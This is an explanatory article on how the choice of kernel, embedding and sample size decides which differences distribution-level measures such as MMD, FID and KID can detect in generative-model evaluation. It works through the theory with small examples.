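# How the choice of similarity measure decides which model errors an evaluation can detect

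## How an evaluation compares two collections of outputs

A generative model is a system that trains on existing images, sounds or texts and produces new ones. A distribution-level evaluation computes a number for how far a collection of hundreds or thousands of the model's outputs differs from a reference collection, usually of human-made work. The number depends on a similarity measure, which determines which outputs count as alike. The evaluation can't detect a fault that leaves the number unchanged, even if the fault is obvious to a person examining the outputs.

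Evaluators compare collections because many generation tasks have no single right answer. A story, for example, can be continued well in many ways, and a good continuation may share hardly a phrase with the one a particular human wrote. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) argues that comparison with a reference text fails for such tasks, and treats evaluation as measuring the gap between two probability distributions, one for the model and one for real data. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*. Grading outputs one by one also misses a lack of variety. If a generator returned the same excellent photograph of a dog every time, each image would pass inspection, and an evaluator would notice the repetition only by looking at the collection.

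The evaluator has to work from samples because the probabilities that each source gives to every possible output are not available to compare directly. Many models define these probabilities only implicitly, as *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) explains, and human writing has no formula for them.

### Turning outputs into vectors

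The evaluator draws a sample from each source and passes every item through an embedding, a function that turns an image, a clip or a text into a vector (a list of numbers). This function is usually a neural network, called the encoder, that was trained earlier for another task. Comparing raw pixels would work badly because, as Bischoff and colleagues note, a white dog and a black dog would look vastly different even though both are dogs. The later layers of an image classifier respond to features such as a dog's nose or an aircraft's wing, so photographs that share these features get similar vectors.

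Evaluators usually encode images with Inception, a network that classifies photographs, and take 2,048 numbers per image from one of its last layers. For text, Liu and colleagues place each passage in a prompt about coherence, feed the prompt to a language model with fixed weights, and take the model's internal activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word in the prompt).

An encoder is useful because it discards information. But it may also give two different outputs the same vector, and then no later calculation on the vectors can distinguish the outputs.

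### Measuring the distance between two clouds

Each collection is now a cloud of points. One common way to compare the clouds starts with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of any two items. A kernel must also behave as an inner product, meaning that each item can be assigned a feature vector such that k(x, y) equals the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. These vectors can include features computed from the embedding's coordinates, such as their squares and products, as well as the coordinates themselves.

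The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between the average feature vectors of two distributions P and Q. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that its square needs nothing but kernel scores:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

E denotes an average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within P to the average similarity within Q, then subtracts twice the average similarity between P and Q. When P and Q are the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

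The choice of features determines which distributions get an MMD of zero even though they differ. Bischoff and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each item is a single number, x. If x is the only feature, MMD is the difference between the two means, so any two distributions with equal means score zero. Adding x² as a second feature makes MMD respond to differences in variance as well, but distributions with the same mean and variance still score zero even if their shapes differ.

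In a simple example, model P writes "AA" or "BB" with equal probability, and model Q writes "AB" or "BA" with equal probability. The two models never write the same string, so anyone who saw a few outputs from each could tell them apart.

Take first a kernel that scores 1 for identical strings and 0 otherwise. Two draws from P coincide half the time, so the average similarity within P is 1/2. The same holds for Q. A string from P never equals a string from Q. So

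MMD² = 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1.

Now take a kernel that counts the positions at which two strings have the same letter. These are its scores for every pair:

| | AA | BB | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AA** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **BB** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **AB** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **BA** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Within P the scores are 2 and 0 in equal measure, which averages to 1. Within Q they also average 1, and between P and Q every score is 1. So

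MMD² = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a position-matching kernel to audit language models and writes out the kernel's feature vector, which has one entry for each letter at each position, equal to 1 if the string has that letter there. Averaged over a model's outputs, the vector lists how often each letter occurs at each position. P and Q both write A in the first position half the time and in the second position half the time, so their average vectors are identical and the distance between them is zero. The two models differ in how the letters are combined, and this kernel has no feature for that.

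### The measures in common use

For image generators, the kernel measure in widest use is the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, define it as the MMD² of Inception embeddings under the cubic kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

where x·y is the inner product of the two embeddings and d is the number of coordinates. Cubing brings in products of up to three coordinates, so KID compares the skewness of the two clouds as well as their means and variances.

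Another frequent choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which scores 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It is characteristic, meaning that its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar. With a very small σ only exact duplicates score, as with the identical-string kernel above. With a very large σ every pair scores close to 1, and the three terms nearly cancel. The median heuristic sets σ to the median distance between the samples, which avoids both extremes but is a rule of thumb.

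The Fréchet distance does without a kernel. It reduces each cloud to its mean vector m and its covariance matrix C, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The formula is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For clouds with a single coordinate and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, this shrinks to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². The value is the squared distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with those means and covariances. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, applied it to Inception features under the name Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID.

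The two-letter models show how much such choices can affect the result. If we embed each string as a pair of numbers, with 0 for A and 1 for B, then P and Q have the same mean and the same variance in each coordinate, but the coordinates are positively correlated under P and negatively correlated under Q. Their covariance matrices therefore differ, and the Fréchet distance is 1, whereas the position-matching kernel gave 0.

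### Telling a difference from sampling noise

These formulas all describe the population value, which is what unlimited samples would give. An actual evaluation has limited samples, and two samples from the same source never match exactly, so the error can be large. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which should be at distance zero. With 10,000 images, FID was still about 8.1. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, obtained an FID of 58.6 between two sets of real ImageNet photographs with a sample size of 512. FID estimates cannot fall below zero, so when the true distance is zero, sampling error can only raise them. Scores from different sample sizes are therefore not comparable.

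KID can be estimated without this bias. The evaluator replaces each average in the MMD² formula with an average over pairs in the samples, leaving out pairs that match an item with itself. The estimate then scatters around the true value, so it can be slightly negative, and a small positive KID may be only noise. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the estimate was essentially zero at 2,000 images.

A permutation test settles how large a value noise alone would produce. It runs as follows.

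1. Compute the distance between the two samples.
2. Pool all the items, shuffle them, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, say B = 500.
4. Count the shuffles whose distance was at least as large as the original one. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (B + 1).
5. Declare a difference if the p-value is no larger than a threshold α fixed beforehand, commonly 0.05.

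If P and Q are equal, the labels "reference" and "model" carry no information. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) describes the labels as exchangeable, meaning that permuting them leaves the joint distribution of the pooled sample unchanged. The original division is then equivalent to a random one, so it will rank among the top 5 per cent at most 5 per cent of the time. The added 1 in the p-value counts the original division. The threshold α is the level of the test, an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test*, note that this guarantee holds at any sample size, but that the test takes a lot of computing time because the work for each shuffle grows with the square of the number of items.

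Liu and colleagues use a simpler baseline. They repeatedly measure the distance between pairs of human-written samples, then report how many standard deviations the model's distance lies above the average of these distances.

A test that limits false alarms may still miss real differences. The probability that it detects a real difference is its power, which depends on the kernel, the embedding, the size and kind of the difference, and the number of samples. Experimenters measure power by creating a known difference, repeatedly drawing fresh samples, and counting rejections. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, do this with embeddings of music, audio and images. They alter one of two samples, run a test with 500 shuffles at level 0.05, and repeat with 20 or more fresh draws. They also run the test on unaltered samples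 to check that the false alarm rate stays near the allowed 5 per cent.

Power is also the right basis for comparing kernels, because raw values of MMD² are not on a common scale. Multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies its MMD² by ten without changing what the test can detect. A rejection is evidence only that the embedded distributions differ, not that the difference matters. A failure to reject does not establish that the two sources are the same.

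### Invisible and undetected differences

The two-letter models are small enough that we can run the test by hand, using every possible division of the pooled strings instead of a random selection. We use the identical-string kernel, for which MMD² is 1, and the usual significance level of 0.05.

With three strings from each model, there are 20 ways to divide the six strings into two groups of three. The true division always gives the largest possible distance because no string occurs in both groups, but swapping the groups gives the same distance. The p-value is therefore at least 2/20, or 0.1. This is above the 0.05 threshold, so the test never rejects and its power is zero, even though the models have no output in common. With four strings each, there are 70 divisions, and the p-value is 2/70, 4/70 or 6/70, depending on which strings were drawn. Only 2/70 is below 0.05, and the power over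 all possible draws is 39/64, about 61 per cent. With five strings each, the p-value never exceeds 4/252, so the test always rejects.

With three samples, the difference between P and Q is undetected under this kernel. Its population value is positive, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from noise. Under the position-matching kernel, the same difference is invisible. Its population value is exactly zero, so collecting more strings only brings the estimate closer to zero. Even with a thousand strings from each model, a test using that kernel would reject only about one time in twenty, which is its false-alarm rate.

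When two collections differ but the test result is not significant, the evaluator cannot tell from that result whether the test missed a difference that the measure can detect or the measure cannot detect the difference at all. If the measure can detect it, more samples or a more sensitive kernel can reveal it. If the measure cannot, the evaluator needs a different kernel when the embedding still holds the relevant information, and a different encoder when it does not.

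The identical-string kernel has a weakness of its own, because it can detect a difference only when the sample contains repeated strings. Suppose that each model chose evenly among a million strings of its own, again with no overlap. MMD² would be two in a million, which is positive, so the kernel could in principle detect the difference. But in a sample of 100 strings from each model, the chance that any string appears twice is about 1 per cent. Without a repeat, every kernel score is zero in the true division and in every shuffle, so the p-value is 1. Gao and colleagues raise this problem for real language models, whose longer completions may contain no duplicates in a small sample. They prefer the position-matching kernel for their audits, even though there are differences it can never detect.

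Both kinds of failure occur in the standard image measures. Chen shows that FID is exactly zero for any two distributions of embeddings with the same mean and covariance, so it cannot detect any other difference between them. KID has a positive population value when covariances differ, but it can still miss the difference in a finite sample. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested a rotation of the point cloud, which changes the covariance and keeps the mean. With 780 samples on each side, KID's kernel detected the rotation in at most 3 of 20 runs.

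## What is proved about differences that a measure can never see

The position-matching kernel gives an MMD of zero for two models that never write the same string. This kind of failure follows from the kernel's formula, so it can be found without drawing samples. Since about 2007, statisticians have proved theorems, all about population values, that establish which kernels miss differences between distributions and which differences they miss.

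### Kernels that separate every pair of distributions

With a characteristic kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, so any difference makes it positive. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) defines a characteristic kernel as a bounded kernel that maps different distributions to different average feature vectors.

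There is an equivalent description in terms of functions. Choose some items z₁, z₂, … and some numbers c₁, c₂, …, and form

f(x) = c₁k(x, z₁) + c₂k(x, z₂) + …

All functions of this form, together with their limits, make up the kernel's function space. Each function has a norm, which measures its size and roughness. MMD is the largest gap between a function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over all functions in the space with norm at most 1. MMD therefore fails to detect a difference between P and Q exactly when every function in the space has the same average under both.

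Kernel classifiers have the same limit. In *Kernel Choice and Classifiability for RKHS Embeddings of Probability Distributions*, Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues consider a classifier that must tell outputs of P from outputs of Q, using a linear loss and a function of norm at most 1 from the kernel's RKHS. They prove that its lowest possible expected loss is exactly minus the MMD. If the MMD is zero, no function in the RKHS does better than one that returns zero for every output.

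*Mean Elements in RKHS* (Fukumizu, 2008) gives a criterion that applies to any bounded kernel, on strings as well as on vectors. The criterion uses the kernel's function space with the constant functions added. The kernel is characteristic exactly when, for every distribution P, this larger space can approximate any function whose mean square under P is finite, with arbitrarily small mean squared error under P.

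The proof shows how to construct a difference that the measure cannot detect. If the approximation fails for some P, there is a nonzero function g whose average under P is zero and whose product with every function in the space also averages to zero under P. Reweighting P in proportion to |g| gives one distribution, and reweighting it in proportion to |g| − g gives another. The two distributions differ, but every function in the space has the same average under both.

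Suppose P chooses evenly among the two-letter strings AA, AB, BA and BB, and g is 1 on AA and BB and −1 on AB and BA. Each letter occurs at each position in one string where g is 1 and one where g is −1, so the product of g with any feature of the position-matching kernel averages to zero under P. The recipe then returns one model that produces all four strings equally often and another that produces only AB and BA, and the MMD between them under this kernel is zero.

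### The condition on frequencies

Fukumizu's criterion is hard to check for a given kernel. Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2009) give a much easier test for translation-invariant kernels on Euclidean space. The score of such a kernel, for example the Gaussian, depends only on the difference x − y.

By a classical theorem of Bochner, every continuous kernel of this kind is a weighted sum (or integral) of waves cos(ω·(x − y)), and none of the weights is negative. The vector ω is the frequency of the wave, which gives its direction and how fast it oscillates. The weights together form the kernel's spectrum, Λ. A trigonometric identity splits each wave into a part for x and a part for y:

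cos(ω·(x − y)) = cos(ω·x) cos(ω·y) + sin(ω·x) sin(ω·y)

So each frequency supplies two features, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). Their averages under P are the real and imaginary parts of φ_P(ω) = E[exp(iω·x)], which is known in probability theory as the characteristic function of P. MMD² adds up the squared gaps between these averages, weighted by the spectrum:

MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω)

Two distributions with the same characteristic function are identical, so any difference between distributions appears at some frequencies. MMD detects the difference if the kernel gives those frequencies weight. A bounded, continuous, translation-invariant kernel is characteristic, meaning that MMD is zero only for identical distributions, exactly when no open region of frequencies has a total weight of zero. The weight can be zero at isolated frequencies because characteristic functions are continuous,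 so two of them can't differ at a single frequency and agree everywhere around it.

The paper lists the spectra of common kernels on the real line. Here t stands for x − y.

| Kernel | Formula | Frequencies with weight | Characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−t²/2σ²) | all | yes |
| Laplace | exp(−σ\|t\|) | all | yes |
| Spline of odd order | a smooth bump, zero beyond a fixed distance | all except isolated points | yes |
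| Sinc | sin(σt)/t | −σ to σ | no |
| Cosine | cos(σt) | −σ and σ only | no |

Any continuous translation-invariant kernel that is zero beyond some distance, but not zero everywhere, is characteristic, and the spline is one example.

If a kernel's spectrum has a gap, there are always two different distributions whose MMD is zero. Take the sinc kernel with σ = 3, which covers only the frequencies from −3 to 3. Let Q have the density q(x) = (1 − cos x)/(πx²), and let P have the density q(x)(1 + cos 4x), which drops to zero at regular intervals and rises to twice q(x) in between. The characteristic function of Q is zero outside the range −1 to 1, and the factor cos 4x adds copies of it between 3 and 5 and between −5 and −3. The characteristic functions of P and Q differ only at those frequencies, which the kernel doesn't cover, so the MMD is exactly zero. The general proof also starts with a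 heavy-tailed density and adds a ripple from the uncovered frequencies, small enough that the density never becomes negative.

A Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 gives a positive MMD² for the stripes, but only about 0.00009, because the weight in its spectrum falls as exp(−σ²ω²/2) and is very small at a frequency of 4. The spectrum of the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − y|) falls far more slowly, and this kernel gives about 0.006. Both kernels give identical items a score of 1, but only a comparison of power would show which needs fewer samples. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also prove that, for a wide class of kernels, characteristic ones included, distinct distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero. The distributions they construct also differ at high frequencies. A characteristic kernel therefore gives a positive MMD for any difference between distributions, but the value can be too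 small to distinguish from sampling noise.

### How "universal" relates to "characteristic"

Many papers discuss universal kernels, which are easy to confuse with characteristic ones. *A Primer on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) explains that the characteristic property is about telling distributions apart, while universality is about approximating functions. A kernel is universal if its function space can approximate every function in some large class, such as all continuous functions on a closed and bounded region, to within any chosen error at every point.

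A universal kernel on such a region is characteristic. If P and Q differ, some continuous function has different averages under them. The kernel's space contains a function close enough to this one everywhere that its averages also differ, so the MMD is positive.

A characteristic kernel can fail to be universal, but only because of constant functions. Suppose a kernel on the four two-letter strings scores 3/4 for identical strings and −1/4 for different ones. This is the identical-string kernel with 1/4 subtracted from every score. The subtraction cancels in the MMD² formula, so the new kernel still separates every pair of distributions, which makes it characteristic. But every function in its space sums to zero over the four strings, so none of them comes close to the constant function 1, and the kernel is not universal.

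*Kernel Distribution Embeddings* (Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf, 2018) shows that this pattern is general. It uses a stronger condition than being characteristic. A kernel is integrally strictly positive definite if the double sum of k(x, y)μ(x)μ(y), or the corresponding integral, is positive for every nonzero assignment μ of positive and negative weights. Such a kernel separates all finite assignments of weights, including those with different totals, whereas a characteristic kernel only has to separate assignments that are non-negative and total 1. The paper proves that a kernel is characteristic exactly when adding a positive constant to it makes it integrally strictly positive definite. The constant adds a feature that records the total weight.

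Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet (2010), in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures*, prove that being universal and being characteristic are equivalent for radial kernels on Euclidean space, which are averages of Gaussians of different widths and depend only on distance. The same holds for translation-invariant kernels that fall to zero at large distances. The commonly used Gaussian and Laplace kernels have both properties.

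Even when a kernel separates all distributions, the MMD between a series of models and the reference can shrink towards zero without the models' distributions approaching the reference. Here, approaching the reference means that the average of every bounded continuous function tends to its average under the reference. *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies* (Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues, 2020) shows that this failure is possible on unbounded spaces, such as the whole of Euclidean space, with some bounded, continuous, characteristic kernels. The result corrects an earlier statement by Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf that no such kernel could fail in this way. For continuous kernels whose functions fade to zero at infinity, the 2020 paper proves that a shrinking MMD guarantees that the models approach the reference exactly when the kernel is integrally strictly positive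 definite, as the Gaussian kernel is.

### Measures with a finite list of features

The frequency test does not apply to KID's cubic kernel, which depends on the inner product x·y rather than the difference x − y. But the cubic kernel is not characteristic either, because it has only finitely many features.

Suppose a measure depends on the outputs only through the averages of m features, and let P be a distribution over N different outputs, with N greater than m + 1.

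1. Treat the N probabilities as unknowns. Holding the m feature averages fixed and keeping the total at 1 imposes m + 1 linear equations.
2. There are more unknowns than equations, so there is a direction in which the probabilities can change while every equation still holds.
3. Move in that direction until one of the probabilities reaches zero. The result is a different distribution with the same m averages and at least one fewer output.
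4. Repeat until at most m + 1 outputs remain.

The final distribution differs from P, but the measure scores the two as identical. This is the standard proof of Carathéodory's theorem in geometry, which also covers continuous distributions as long as the averages are finite. P could have produced every output that remains, so checking the outputs one at a time would reveal nothing wrong.

FID compares the means and covariances of Inception embeddings, which depend on 2,048 averages of single coordinates and 2,098,176 averages of squares and pairwise products, or 2,100,224 features in total. The argument therefore shows that for any reference distribution with finite covariances, some generator that returns only images from a fixed set of at most 2,100,225 has a population FID of exactly zero. For KID, which also uses products of three coordinates, the limit is about 1.4 billion images. These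 are upper limits, and a much smaller set may be enough.

**Means and covariances.** Polynomial kernels of low degree show how the blind spot changes with the features. In the 2009 paper, Sriperumbudur and colleagues work out the first two cases. For k(x, y) = x·y, MMD² is the squared distance between the means. For k(x, y) = (1 + x·y)² it is

MMD² = 2‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q + μ_Pμ_Pᵀ − μ_Qμ_Qᵀ‖²

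where μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance matrix and the second term adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. This is zero exactly when the means and the covariances agree. The Fréchet distance is zero under the same condition, so FID and a quadratic kernel on Inception embeddings have the same blind spot, although they weigh visible differences in different ways.

Chen proves that for any distribution with finite second moments and a nonzero covariance matrix, a different distribution has the same mean and covariance. Every realistic reference meets these conditions, so a measure that compares only means and covariances cannot distinguish it from at least one other distribution. If the reference is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example, and if it is Gaussian, one can construct a non-Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance.

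Chen also tested this on Inception embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs, using a two-peaked distribution built to match their mean and covariance. With 2,000 samples on each side, FID was 24.5 for the two-peaked set and 24.3 for a second set of real photographs. With 25,000 samples, both were about 2.0. The extra data reduced sampling error but did not make the two sets easier to tell apart. In another run, with 2,500 samples, Chen adjusted the two-peaked set to match the reference sample's own mean and covariance. Its FID fell to 0.003, while held-out real photographs scored 19.5. Chen also made actual images that FID cannot distinguish from real photographs, by optimising visual noise to match the photographs' Inception moments.

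**Third moments.** The cubic kernel adds one more layer. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski give an exact formula for its MMD²:

MMD²(P, Q) = (3/d)‖ΔM₁‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²

M₁ is the mean vector, M₂ and M₃ are the tables of averages of all products of two and three coordinates, and Δ denotes the difference in each between P and Q. The formula follows from expanding the kernel as (1 + u)³ = 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³, where u = x·y/d. The constant 1 cancels in MMD². Since (x·y)ʲ is the inner product of the tables of j-fold products for x and y, each remaining term becomes a squared distance between averaged tables.

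The three terms are never negative, so they can't cancel, and KID is zero exactly when all moments up to the third agree. For the two-letter models, with A embedded as 0 and B as 1, the formula gives 0 + 0.375 + 0.1875 = 0.5625, so the cubic kernel detects the difference that position matching cannot.

Since M₁ has d entries, M₂ has d² and M₃ has d³, the formula makes MMD² equal to three times the average squared gap in the means, plus three times the average squared gap in the second moments, plus the average squared gap in the third moments. For Inception embeddings, the second-moment average covers more than four million entries. If a generator gets the correlation between one pair of features wrong and everything else right, only two of those entries and a small fraction of the third moments change, so KID is positive but extremely small.

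Another drawback of polynomial kernels is that their scores have no upper limit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that for any unbounded kernel, there are distributions whose MMD is undefined because the necessary averages do not exist. The cubic formula needs finite third moments, which embeddings that stay within a fixed range always have.

### An example with three values

A one-dimensional example makes the third-moment limit easy to check. Let P be the standard normal distribution. Let Q return −√3 with probability 1/6, 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 with probability 1/6. A histogram would separate them at once, because P spreads over the whole line and Q takes three values. These are their moments, the averages of x, x², x³ and so on:

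| Power of x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Three values | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The two distributions have the same first five moments. The Fréchet distance uses only the first two and the cubic kernel only the first three, so both give exactly zero.

A Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 gives a positive value. These are its three averages:

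- within P: 1/√3 ≈ 0.57735
- within Q: 1/2 + (4/9)e^(−3/2) + (1/18)e^(−6) ≈ 0.59931
- between P and Q: (1/√2)(2/3 + (1/3)e^(−3/4)) ≈ 0.58274

So MMD² = 0.57735 + 0.59931 − 2 × 0.58274 ≈ 0.011.

The frequency formula shows why MMD² is small. The characteristic functions are exp(−ω²/2) for P and 2/3 + (1/3)cos(√3ω) for Q, and they agree closely near ω = 0 because P and Q have matching moments. The gap between them is 0.007 at ω = 1, 0.22 at ω = 2 and 0.81 at ω = 3, but the weight in the kernel's spectrum at ω = 3 is only about 1 per cent of its value at ω = 0. Doubling the bandwidth concentrates the spectrum on still lower frequencies and reduces MMD² by a factor of roughly 240, to about 0.00005, although the kernel is characteristic at both bandwidths.

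A polynomial kernel of higher degree would also distinguish this pair. The kernel (1 + xy)⁶ includes the sixth moment and gives an MMD² of (15 − 9)² = 36. But a distribution on four suitably chosen values, with suitable probabilities, matches the first seven moments of the normal distribution, so the MMD² between those two distributions is zero under the same kernel. The same construction gives an undetectable difference for a polynomial kernel of any degree.

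A kernel can avoid this limitation by including terms of every degree. In their 2010 paper, Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that exp(x·y), which contains products of any number of coordinates, is universal, and therefore characteristic, on every closed and bounded region. A simpler fix for KID is to add a Gaussian kernel to the cubic one. The MMD² of a sum of kernels is the sum of their MMD² values, so the total is zero only if the Gaussian part is zero, which requires identical distributions of embeddings.

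### The embedding is part of the kernel

In an actual evaluation, the kernel compares embeddings and never the outputs themselves. If e(x) is the embedding of output x, the measure in use has the kernel

K(x, y) = k(e(x), e(y)).

K is itself a kernel on outputs. Even if k is characteristic, the MMD under K is zero whenever P and Q produce the same distribution of vectors.

If e maps two different outputs to the same vector, any two models that differ only in how they divide probability between those outputs have an MMD of zero. If e is injective, each vector comes from only one output, so equal distributions of vectors imply equal distributions of outputs. So when k is characteristic, K is characteristic exactly when e is injective.

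**Images.** Inception fails this condition even on small pictures, because there are more possible images than possible vectors. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colour channels, takes 98,304 bits to specify, while an embedding of 2,048 numbers at 32 bits each takes only 65,536. Some images must therefore share a vector. We can't tell from these counts which images do, or whether a generator would ever produce them, since nearly all possible images are meaningless noise.

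*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a result in the other direction for transformers that read text from left to right, the design behind most current language models. With probability one, two different input texts never give such a model the same internal state at the last token.

The proof treats the gap between a model's states for two texts as a smooth function of the model's weights. For any two different texts, some choice of weights makes the gap nonzero. For this type of smooth function, it follows that a random initialisation has zero probability of producing weights that make the gap exactly zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this remains true after a finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding two different texts that had the same state, and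 they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from a model's hidden states.

Liu and colleagues take their embeddings for text evaluation from a last-token state of this kind, so the theorem is relevant to their measure. But the theorem assumes that the model's numbers are exact, and computers round them. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to 16.6 bits. Beyond about 4,000 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible states, so some different texts must share a state.

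Other steps in an evaluation can also undo injectivity. If the software cuts every text off after 512 tokens, two stories that differ only after that point get the same vector. MAUVE, a score for generated text, groups embeddings into clusters and compares how many human and model texts fall into each one. Two texts in the same cluster count as the same, however different their embeddings are.

Many evaluators use separate embedding models that turn a passage into a single vector, and the evidence about these models comes from experiments. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a system to recover a text from its vector. The system guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target vector and corrects the guess, over several rounds. It recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages word for word, so for most short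 passages the vector holds enough information to identify the text. This does not prove injectivity, and the failures do not prove that two texts share a vector, since the search may have missed the right text.

These results show that the vector contains information about the text, but not that a kernel gives this information noticeable weight, because distinct vectors can still be very close together. An inversion algorithm can use a difference in the fourth decimal place, but a kernel with a wide bandwidth treats two vectors that differ by so little as nearly identical.

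A simple bound makes this precise. Suppose model Q produces the same texts as model P, except that it gets one digit wrong in each, and suppose the change moves every embedding by at most a distance δ. Under a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, the squared distance between the feature vectors of the original and the altered text is 2 − 2exp(−δ²/2σ²), which is never more than δ²/σ². Averaging over texts can't increase the distance, so

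MMD² ≤ δ²/σ².

If every text contains a wrong digit that moves its embedding by 1 per cent of the bandwidth σ, MMD² is still at most 0.0001. The median heuristic makes this likely, because it sets σ to a typical distance between unrelated texts, and a single wrong digit usually moves an embedding much less than that.

Reducing the bandwidth to δ would make the kernel sensitive to the digit. But typical texts would then lie 100 bandwidths apart and score exp(−5000), which is effectively zero, so the kernel would have the same weakness in small samples as the identical-string kernel.

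## What is proved about differences lost in limited samples

In the wrong-digit example, a real difference had an MMD² of at most 0.0001 under a characteristic kernel. An evaluation can detect a value this small only if the sampling noise is even smaller. The MMD² and the noise both depend on the kernel and the number of coordinates, and the noise also depends on the number of samples.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues take a smooth density q(x), multiply it by 1 + ½ sin(νπx) to add a ripple of frequency ν, and estimate the MMD² between the two densities from 1,000 samples of each. As ν rises, the ripple stays just as deep and still displaces about 16 per cent of the probability, but the estimate under a Gaussian kernel falls towards zero because the kernel gives high frequencies very little weight.

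### The power formula

Suppose an evaluator draws n outputs from each source and computes the unbiased estimate of MMD². If the sources are the same, the estimate scatters around zero with a spread proportional to 1/n. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows that, for a fixed number of coordinates, the limiting distribution is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, each with its mean subtracted. The test therefore rejects when the estimate exceeds a threshold c/n, where c depends on the kernel, the distribution and the level of the test, but not on n.

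If the sources differ, the estimate scatters around the true MMD² with a standard deviation of about s/√n. For large n this scatter is close to normal, which gives

power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/s − c/(√n · s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term is the ratio of signal to noise, and it grows with √n. The second is the cost of limiting false alarms, and it fades as n grows. So for any fixed difference with a positive MMD², the power eventually approaches 1.

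For any output z, let f(z) be its average similarity to outputs of P minus its average similarity to outputs of Q. MMD² is the average of f under P minus its average under Q, and s² is four times the sum of the variances of f under P and under Q. A kernel works well when f separates P and Q and varies little within each.

When the difference is small, f is nearly flat and s is close to zero. Most of the noise is then scatter that would exist even if the two sources were identical. If this scatter is roughly normal with standard deviation τ/n, the power at level 0.05 is about Φ(n · MMD²/τ − 1.64). Yan and Zhang prove a formula of this form for high-dimensional data. Under this formula, halving MMD² while τ stays the same doubles the number of samples needed for the same power.

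### Means count for more than covariances

With a wide bandwidth, a Gaussian kernel responds much more to differences in means than to differences in covariances. To derive this, write r for the distance between x and y and expand the kernel in powers of 1/σ²:

k(x, y) = 1 − r²/(2σ²) + r⁴/(8σ⁴) − …

Now substitute each term into the MMD² formula. The constant 1 cancels. The average of r² is 2 Tr Σ_P within P, 2 Tr Σ_Q within Q, and ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr Σ_P + Tr Σ_Q between them. The traces, which are the total variances, cancel too, and what remains is

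MMD² ≈ ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²/σ².

Covariances first appear in the r⁴ term. For two Gaussian distributions with equal means, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski derive

MMD² ≈ [(Tr Σ_P − Tr Σ_Q)² + 2‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖²]/(4σ⁴),

where the last norm adds up the squares of the matrix's entries.

Suppose P is the standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and σ² = 200, which is about what the median heuristic would choose because the squared distance between two draws averages 200. If Q has its mean shifted by a distance of 1, the first formula gives 1/200 = 0.005. If Q keeps the mean but has variance 1.2 in half the coordinates and 0.8 in the other half, the total variance is unchanged and the squared entries of the covariance difference add up to 4. The second formula then gives 8/160,000 = 0.00005.

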